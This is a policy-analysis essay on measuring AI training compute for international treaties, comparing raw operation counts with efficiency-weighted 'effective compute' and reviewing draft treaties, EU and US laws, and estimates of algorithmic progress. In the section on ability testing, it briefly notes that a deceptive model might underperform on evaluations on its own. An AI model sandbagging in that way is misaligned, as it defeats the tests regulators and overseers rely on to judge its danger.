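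Their earlier use of the idea is also weaker evidence for it, because they were solving an easier problem. A company that tests at every fourfold step compares each model with its own previous one. If it doubles its compute and its new method is twice as efficient as the old one, effective compute has grown fourfold, and the company doesn't need to know how either method compares with anyone else's. A trigger of 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP is an absolute level, so it requires a common reference for rival laboratories, some of them in rival states, that keep their methods secret from one another.

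No treaty proposal appears to have adopted a weighted unit so far. The drafters of treaty texts have set their limits in raw operations and left later meetings to change the numbers as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which studies how states could check each other's compliance, also uses a limit on total training compute, but as a stand-in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement might ideally allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they considered the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped to analyse such a rule in detail. They list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification but do not build it into the unit.

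## The case for unweighted triggers

Some critics of weighting would count operations without weighting them and lower the limit as training methods improve. Others would not base the trigger on training compute at all, because much of a model's capability now comes from things that a count of training operations leaves out.

### A fact and a judgement

Whether a run of 10^24 operations is dangerous in a given year is a judgement, and people who favour a raw count want the parties to make it once, for everyone, when they set the limit. Applying the limit then requires only the number of operations in a run, a fact that leaves little room for argument. An efficiency weight moves the judgement into the count. A developer who dislikes the result can then dispute the reference method, the choice of test or the small trial runs, and a government protecting its leading laboratory could keep the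 dispute going for years.

Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a measure for regulators and recommended against it for now. Researchers had not agreed which kind of performance to measure, or at what stage of a model's development. Forecasts made before training were unreliable, and an outside body would need access to the company's methods to check the figure. Publishing it could also show rivals how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler also worried that a number combining compute with ability would look like a complete measure of risk and might discourage people from assessing the risk properly. They thought a standard version of the measure might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

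A raw limit also has weaknesses. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Better training methods undermine the second condition, so supporters of a raw count would lower the limit, and some would also try to slow improvements in those methods.

### Limits in draft treaties

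Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that is far better than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which sets three limits, all measured in raw operations.

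| Limit | What it covers | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The state reports the run in advance, opens the code and data to inspection, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training, chiefly of models that existed before the agreement | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |

The drafters explain each limit. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so hobbyists would not cross that limit by accident. The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already above 10^24. Anyone can download many of them, so the drafters saw no practical way to stop people using them. But they thought a treaty could stop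 large modifications, and they set the limit of 10^23 to do that.

The drafters set the ban below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 methods, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would use up a tenfold margin in about 25 months. A single advance could also use up most of that margin at once. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

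Scher and colleagues therefore don't rely on the margin alone. Their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and limit runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that inspectors would otherwise have to watch ever smaller clusters, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. If the restriction worked, training methods would stay the same, much as uranium's properties do, so a limit on raw compute would keep its meaning. Restricting research is a far more intrusive response to algorithmic progress than weighting compute, which only tries to measure that progress.

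Even this draft gives operations some weighting. It uses the number of operations in the format the developer used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't halve the count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to halt training runs above a threshold and suggests 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would license large runs and ban the largest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Four of the eight set limits on training, all using a raw count of operations, while the other four deal mainly with verification and leave the limits open.

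| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which is more than six years of efficiency gains at a threefold improvement each year. For now, the drafters' disagreement about how much risk to accept is far larger than any efficiency weight could settle. This modestly favours the raw count, because it shows the disagreement clearly in a single number.

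### Who lowers the limit, and by how much

An expert panel could meet regularly to revise a raw limit, but the panel would still need some basis for choosing the new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a set of broad ability tests. The panel would adjust the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They leave the details to further research, but the simplest version is a proportion:

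new limit = old limit × (compute now needed / compute needed before)

If a level of performance that used to take 10^25 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^24, a limit of 10^25 would fall to 4 × 10^24. The limit would also include a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

They would not use test results as the trigger itself, because a test for known dangers can miss unknown ones. Using tests to adjust a limit is easier, since the panel only has to compare two models' general performance. The rule's weakness is that the limit moves only after somebody has trained the more efficient model and its compute has become known, so a laboratory can keep benefiting from the old limit by keeping a better method secret.

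The European Union can amend its compute threshold but has no formula for doing so. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may be a misunderstanding, since better chips only make the operations cheaper. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the Act has no automatic adjustment.

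So far the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied the question for the Commission's research centre, recommended 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

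Lobbying may play a part in these calls to raise the threshold, but there is also a good argument for them. The AI Act defines the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that its threshold should rise as those models grow. If the purpose is instead to catch any model that could help build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve. An efficiency weight serves only this second purpose. States would have to decide which purpose they had before they could say whether an unweighted limit was out of date.

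### What the laws count

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include an annex on training compute. Developers must count all computing that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The guidelines also cover models built from other models. A company that modifies someone else's model may take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company cannot know the original figure and the model counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. When a smaller model is derived from a larger one, the larger model's compute also counts toward whether the smaller one is a general-purpose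 model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. New York's RAISE Act, passed the same year, also uses 10^26. Neither law gives more weight to operations that come from a better training method.

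### When the two approaches are the same

If every run in a given year has the same weight, raising that weight is equivalent to lowering a raw compute limit. A run with weight w reaches a weighted trigger T when its raw compute reaches T / w, so all runs that year face the same raw limit. The table starts from a trigger of 10^25 and assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year.

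| Year | Weight for every run | Weighted trigger | Equivalent raw limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 27 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The two rules would always require notice for the same runs. For example, a run of 2 × 10^24 operations needs no notice in years 0 and 1 under either rule. In year 2 it needs notice under both, because its effective compute is 1.8 × 10^25, above the trigger, and its raw compute is above the new limit of 1.1 × 10^24.

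Much of the disagreement over weighting then disappears, because both rules require someone to estimate how much methods have improved. A panel that lowers the limit by a factor of three has made the same disputable estimate as one that triples the weight. Both rules also become harder to enforce in the same way, since by year 3 they apply to runs 27 times smaller than at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to find most data centres with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but the chances of detection drop sharply for smaller sites.

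The rules differ only when runs in the same year get different weights. Suppose one laboratory's method is three times as efficient as the common weight implies, which is a one-year lead if efficiency triples each year. Under a common limit, that laboratory can train a model equivalent to three times the trigger without giving notice. With a six-month lead, it could reach about 1.7 times the trigger. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how far apart the laboratories are in efficiency at any one time. A falling raw limit can account for the speed of progress, which features heavily in arguments for effective compute.

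The parties could also cover a one-year lead by setting the common limit at a third of the level they had in mind. Ordinary developers would then have to notify runs that the treaty was not aimed at, but this is a small burden if it avoids arguments about each laboratory's methods. The burden would be much greater under a ban, because the lower limit would prohibit work that the parties meant to allow. Individual weights are therefore most useful where the duty is severe and the laboratories' methods differ widely. They would matter less under Scher and colleagues' draft, because a list of approved techniques should keep methods fairly similar.

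### Compute that the count misses

In a joint article with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, the research group Epoch AI accepts that if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could handle it by updating their thresholds. But it objects that training now consists of many different kinds of work, and that nobody knows how much each adds to a model's ability or how they interact.

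One of the three problems it describes is that operations differ in value. Its example compares GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with o1, which OpenAI apparently made by training GPT-4o further in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and thinks that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The extra training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because o1 also spends longer on each answer. Still, if Epoch AI's guess is right, a raw count of operations would differ by less than 10% between two models of very different ability.

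Much of the relevant compute also falls outside the training run. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed about 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would take 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The ratio comes from small, old models and may not carry over, but a student clearly needs less compute than its teacher. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data (training material written by another model) took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and developers also train separate reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the revoked American order did not, and Epoch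 AI knew of no rule that counted the compute used for reward models.

Epoch AI's remaining problem is that a model can become much more capable after training if it is given a web browser and programming tools, or if it uses more compute to produce each answer (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a system trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Ansari found no mention of inference in the compute thresholds of the EU's law, the revoked US order or Britain's emerging code of practice.

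Adding inference compute to the total would not be a simple fix. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer could finish training below the threshold, and a customer could push the system over it a year later. The effect is somewhat limited because gains from additional inference compute tend to level off. The same paper doubts that someone with a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute without substantial research.

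An efficiency weight measured on the finished model would address some of these omissions, because it would reflect reasoning training and distillation regardless of how much compute they used. But it would be available too late for advance notice, and it would still not reflect tools or inference compute that users add later.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute is a sound basis for predicting risk. To justify a threshold, regulators would have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. Hooker found no justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use these numbers.

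Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years, and by then many larger models scored lower. This is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because it compares models by parameter count. A developer who trains a model a twentieth the size on twenty times as much text uses about the same compute. Some of the gain probably came from training small models for longer, and a count of operations would include that extra training.

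Biology is a stronger example against weighting. The revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model soon exceeded it sixfold without any clear sign of being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Weighting operations by efficiency would not have helped in either case, because compute itself was a poor indicator of danger.

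Hooker would rank each year's models by an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry governments, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10% instead of using a fixed threshold. A fixed share gives regulators a predictable amount of work but suits a treaty badly. A developer could not tell before training whether a model would rank in the top tenth, and a model dangerous enough to be in the top tenth one year could drop out the next only because others had overtaken it.

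### Testing the model or regulating the developer

A treaty could base its trigger on a model's tested abilities, as the large AI companies do in their own safety policies. Tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and they can detect a gain in ability whether it came from pre-training, distillation or a new algorithm.

Heim and Koessler list several problems with testing what a model can do. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing a test does not prove that the model lacks the ability. A deceptive model might underperform on its own, and a developer can choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. A government that wanted to avoid a treaty duty would have reason to encourage this. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on ability, but they settled for limits on the number of operations used in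 training because nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as another option, which would avoid having to define each kind of compute. Duties would begin when a developer passed a certain size, and would then cover all its models, including distilled and unreleased ones. California already does some of this by placing its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Safeguards agreements offer a rough precedent, since they define every reactor as a facility, however little nuclear material it holds.

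An organisation's size is easy to establish in advance, but revenue would be a poor measure of it in a treaty. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a small company that distils a leading model may have very little. Spending is better in principle, though governments can hide it in other budgets. The number of AI chips an organisation controls would probably work best, but the treaty would then be counting compute again, as capacity instead of operations.

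Governments could also control the use of models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen already have some supporting commercial technology. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself, which is the case a treaty between rival powers has to address.

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler in reply to Hooker's essay, say that critics expect too much of the thresholds. If compute is only a first filter, it doesn't have to track danger closely. Epoch AI agrees that compute could still be used to identify which models deserve scrutiny, since the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear where developers spend the most.

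The reply works well for harmless models above the limit. Under the AI Act, a developer can avoid the extra duties by showing that a model poses no systemic risk. The reply works much less well for dangerous models below the limit, because the filter can miss a distilled or heavily post-trained model, which is then never sent for testing. A second trigger based on the developer's chips would catch such a model if it came from a large laboratory, but not if it came from a small group that started from a downloaded model.

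## Whether one efficiency weight exists

A treaty can use a single number as an efficiency weight only if one training method's efficiency relative to another is about the same at every size of run and on every test. Researchers disagree about how often this is true, and even more about how fast methods improve on average. A panel would need to know that average rate before it could adjust a common weight or a limit on raw compute.

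### Estimates from released models

The cheapest way to estimate progress is to use models that developers have already released. A researcher collects their training compute, release dates and test results, then fits a formula that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of everything else. Researchers usually call everything else algorithmic progress, although it includes better data.

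Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. According to the summary in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

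Anson Ho, the lead author, has since criticised this estimate in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for a treaty because differences between laboratories at one time are the main reason to give each run its own weight.

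Ho also worked on a second estimate, which tackles the problem that tests go out of date. Once the leading models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and placed the models and tests on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. They then related capability to compute:

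C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

The estimate of k uses three generations of Llama, Meta's openly released family of models, because models within a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly improvement was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold. The individual results are much less consistent.

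| Models used to find k | k | Yearly improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means that compute explains little of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to better methods. The researchers could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. After two years, a panel would set the weight at 16 if it relied on Llama 2 and at 400 if it relied on Llama 3.1.

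A researcher can also do without most of the formula by choosing a level of ability, listing the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drawing a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A weighted average across levels of ability gave about a 60-fold improvement per year, while the median level gave 16-fold. Rates at individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year, and the lowest came from two models released five weeks apart. MIRI expected about a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

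A commenter on the post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, because their developers had apparently used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both reduced the average only to 44 and left the median at 16, and the commenter dropped that objection. The commenter still objected that developers may tune newer models to the tests and that newer models often use more compute to answer each question, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

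The post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly anyone can match a model that already exists. Followers have an advantage because they can train on a leading model's outputs. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a model as dangerous as a known one needs to use the catch-up rate, and an estimate that covers only pre-training will be too low.

### Experiments on the methods themselves

Released models differ in many ways at once, so nobody can be sure which change produced which gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own models instead. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

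Most components changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. Going back to an LSTM, a common type of language model before the transformer, reduced efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. A treaty panel therefore couldn't publish a factor for each technique and tell developers to multiply the ones they use.

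A gain of less than eightfold is tiny beside the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the runs got larger, which may explain the difference. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of compute used for 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between data and parameters.

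This is a long extrapolation from small experiments. The largest model had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the gap between the two scaling exponents changes by 25% in either direction. Tadepalli quotes the total as 6,930, so it has also changed between versions of the paper.

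### What two years of disagreement would do

The newest estimates still differ. In October 2026 Tadepalli combined four of them into a rate of about 2.5× a year. Half the weight in that average goes to the falling cost of running models, which suits a study of automated research but is the wrong quantity for a limit on training. Averaging only the other three would give just under 2× a year.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record is fully documented, which is rare in this field. The records suggest efficiency gains of 1.6 times a year with the data held constant, and about 2.2 times with a rough allowance for better data. At the high end, Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included,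 though Ho says that figure might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Small models, fixed data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | Average of four estimates, partly the cost of running models |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
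| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50×) | Test scores of leading models |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | Best guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |

AI companies have better data but publish little of it. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold.

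*The Closing Window* reports that published estimates of efficiency growth range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Suppose a treaty starts with a weight of 1 and a trigger of 10^25 effective FLOP, and a panel updates the weight after two years.

| | 3× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after two years | 3² = 9 | 60² = 3,600 |
| Raw compute that reaches the trigger | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

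The two weights differ by a factor of 400. With the lower one, the treaty would still apply only to large industrial runs, but with the higher one it would apply to a run that sixteen H100 chips could finish in about two days. Experts could defend either weight in good faith, and a state could choose whichever suited it.

The parties could close part of the gap by deciding what to measure, since the figure of 3 is for pre-training over a decade and the figure of 60 is for catch-up by any means over two years. A large disagreement would remain, because even Tadepalli's range of 1.5 to 7.5 a year compounds to 2.3 to 57 after two years, a difference of about 25 times.

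### The size of the run

A yearly average could be uncertain while the weight of a particular method was still perfectly definite. Whether it is definite depends on the scaling laws of the two methods. Loss falls towards a floor that no method can get below, and the part above the floor falls as a power of compute. Suppose that power is −0.05 for the reference method and −0.06 for a new one. The reference method matches the new one when

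a × C_ref^(−0.05) = b × C^(−0.06),

where a and b are constants. Solving for C_ref gives a constant times C^1.2. The weight is C_ref / C, so it grows as C^0.2. Between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP compute rises by a factor of 100,000, and the weight rises by 100,000^0.2, which is 10.

A developer who honestly measured the weight in trial runs at 10^21 FLOP would then report a tenth of the true figure for a run at 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Such a method could get a weight below 1 in the trials and still produce the strongest model.

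The developer could measure the slope with trial runs of several sizes and extend it to the planned run, but the answer would be sensitive to small errors. If the gap of 0.01 between the exponents were uncertain by 25%, the weight might grow by a factor of 5.6 to 18 between 10^21 and 10^26.

Measured exponents differ greatly between the LSTM and the transformer, but several years of refinements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer. By the same calculation, the weight grows as compute to the power 0.39, or nearly ninetyfold when compute rises 100,000-fold. They measured −0.089 for a transformer with components from around 2017, so the weight between that and the modern transformer would grow only 1.7 times over the same span.

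Results from the speed competition are consistent with this. Gundlach found similar gains for its small and medium models, if anything slightly larger for the small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* went further and treated changes in the exponents as negligible, because formulas that allowed for them fitted the data no better. That fit is weak evidence, because compute budgets grew as methods improved, which makes it hard to distinguish statistically between a better method and an old one used at a larger scale. The experiments are small, but they vary one thing at a time, so they deserve more trust on this question.

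The choice of reference method also matters a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but for the same models it stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. A treaty would do much better with a recent reference method than with an old one, though its parties would have to replace that method when the next big change of architecture comes.

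A treaty might itself change which methods researchers develop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they kept making runs larger. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to methods that get more out of small runs. A limit on compute would not necessarily stop them from finding such methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. Weights measured before a treaty took effect could therefore be a poor guide to the methods developers used under it.

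### The ability tested

Effective compute measures performance, so a model that does better on the chosen test always has more of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its mathematics index by enough to set a record, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A treaty would therefore rank Astra higher if it measured effective compute on mathematics and Fable higher if it used software engineering, regardless of how much compute each company had used in training.

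Better data can have the same effect. Gundlach describes a replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that matched the original on a common-sense test after training on less than a third as much text. The new text came from web pages filtered for educational value, and Gundlach cautions that it may simply resemble the test more closely. A developer who chose data for its value in coding would likewise raise the weight on coding tests, perhaps without changing the weight on general language.

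*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how common this is. It uses older models to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checks those limits against newer models. The limits held on four of six tests, with an error below 2%, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. So an efficiency weight based on mathematics would have risen over this period, while one based on any of the four stable tests would have barely changed.

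None of the yearly estimates in the table above isolates biology, although the parties to a treaty might care about it most. Suppose a run of 10^25 operations has a weight of 3 on general text, 12 on code and 2 on biology, and the trigger is 5 × 10^25 weighted operations. The parties would have to give notice of the run only if the treaty used the code weight. They could use the highest weight, which is cautious but would catch many models that are only good at programming. They could also set a separate trigger for each hazard, but then they would no longer have a single unit.

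The efficiency weight depends on the pass mark as well as the subject. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that this result depends on the pass mark. An easier mark makes the gain look smaller, because early methods could have reached it with a little more compute. With a harder mark, early methods might have needed an arbitrary amount. Hernandez and Brown also warned that for a new ability the factor can be so large that it means little. If the reference method could never acquire the ability, C_ref is infinite and the weight is undefined. The weight may therefore be unusable for new and dangerous abilities, where a treaty would most need it.

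### Post-training on the same scale

Researchers convert post-training into compute by estimating how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect. They plot test scores against compute for models without post-training, find the post-trained model's score on that curve, and read off the compute.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the model then scores as well on mathematics as an unrefined model trained with 10^26 FLOP, its weight for mathematics is 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^25), or about 9. If it writes history essays only as well as an unrefined model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its weight for history essays is 1.

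The first of these figures is realistic. Epoch AI's collected estimates include a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on hard science and mathematics questions, though part of it comes from the extra compute these models use for each answer. Epoch AI also says there is too little public data on post-training compute for a reliable trend.

The value of a reinforcement learning operation relative to a pre-training operation also varies with scale and with how models are scored. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, in which researchers divided a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, it was best to spend nearly everything on pre-training, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. More pre-training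 could also be the better choice when the researchers gave a model sixteen attempts at each problem instead of one.

A distilled model has a high weight because it needs so little compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation alone does not give developers abilities beyond those of the largest models they have already trained. Distillation's advantage is greatest for small models and shrinks towards the frontier, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. A single multiplier for a new architecture, reinforcement learning and distillation would therefore average effects that change in opposite directions as models get larger.

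### How good a weight would have to be

Uranium has a similar problem. The effective kilogram uses the square of enrichment for every state, although the exponent that best matches critical mass depends on the reflector, and a state with an enrichment plant would need a quite different one. The rule still works because enrichment is a physical property that does not depend on the size of the lot. Any error in the weight is therefore always the same, and states can allow for it once, when they set the limit. The error in an efficiency weight, by contrast, changes with the test, the reference method and the size of the training run.

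An inexact weight can still correctly place most runs above or below a trigger. If the parties would tolerate an error of a factor of three, about a year of progress at the rate in the 2024 estimate, researchers could check whether a single weight stays within that error.

A test of the weight would have to begin with scale. If developers measure the weight at 10^21 FLOP and apply it at 10^25, it must not grow by more than a factor of three while compute grows by a factor of 10,000. The weight can therefore grow no faster than compute to the power 0.12, so if the reference method's scaling exponent is −0.05, the new method's can be no steeper than −0.056. The two transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared would meet this limit, with the weight growing by a factor of about 1.5. The transformer and the LSTM would not, with the weight growing by a factor of about 36. These results come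 from runs at least a thousand times smaller than the trials a treaty would use, so the useful experiment is to train several current methods at a range of sizes, up to perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and check whether the small runs predict the large ones. Epoch AI also wants larger experiments, as well as measurements of the gains from data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues left out.

Researchers should then test the same models on coding, biology and general language. A single weight would be adequate if the three results for each method fell within a factor of three of each other, or if they at least put the same runs above the trigger. Researchers should record their predictions before the large runs finish, much as Zhang and colleagues fitted their limits on old models and tested them on new ones. A few clear failures, such as a method with a weight of 2 on text and 20 on biology,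 would be enough to show that the treaty needed separate weights or a different trigger.

On present evidence, a single weight would probably pass these tests for the pre-training of fairly similar transformers, when judged by their loss on general text. It would probably fail for reasoning models and distilled models. Leading developers now put much of their effort into post-training, so a weight that worked only for pre-training would accurately measure a shrinking part of what makes a model dangerous.

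## Whether inspectors could calculate and check the figure

The effective kilogram count for enriched uranium depends on two physical properties, weight and enrichment, so a second laboratory can repeat an inspector's measurements and should get the same answer.

Weighing the material is the easiest step. To measure enrichment, laboratories usually use a mass spectrometer, which gives the atoms in a tiny sample an electric charge, separates them by mass, and compares the amounts of uranium-235 and uranium-238. Gamma-ray detectors can measure enrichment more quickly and without a sample, but the result is rougher. If the uranium is in a compound, the laboratory also has to measure how much of the weight is uranium.

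The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainty, as one standard deviation, that a typical laboratory or inspector should achieve in a single measurement. Its estimates draw on more than thirty years of inspectors' measurements of material that operators had already measured.

| What the inspector measures | Method | Uncertainty |
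|---|---|---|
| Weight up to 20 kg | Electronic balance | 0.03% |
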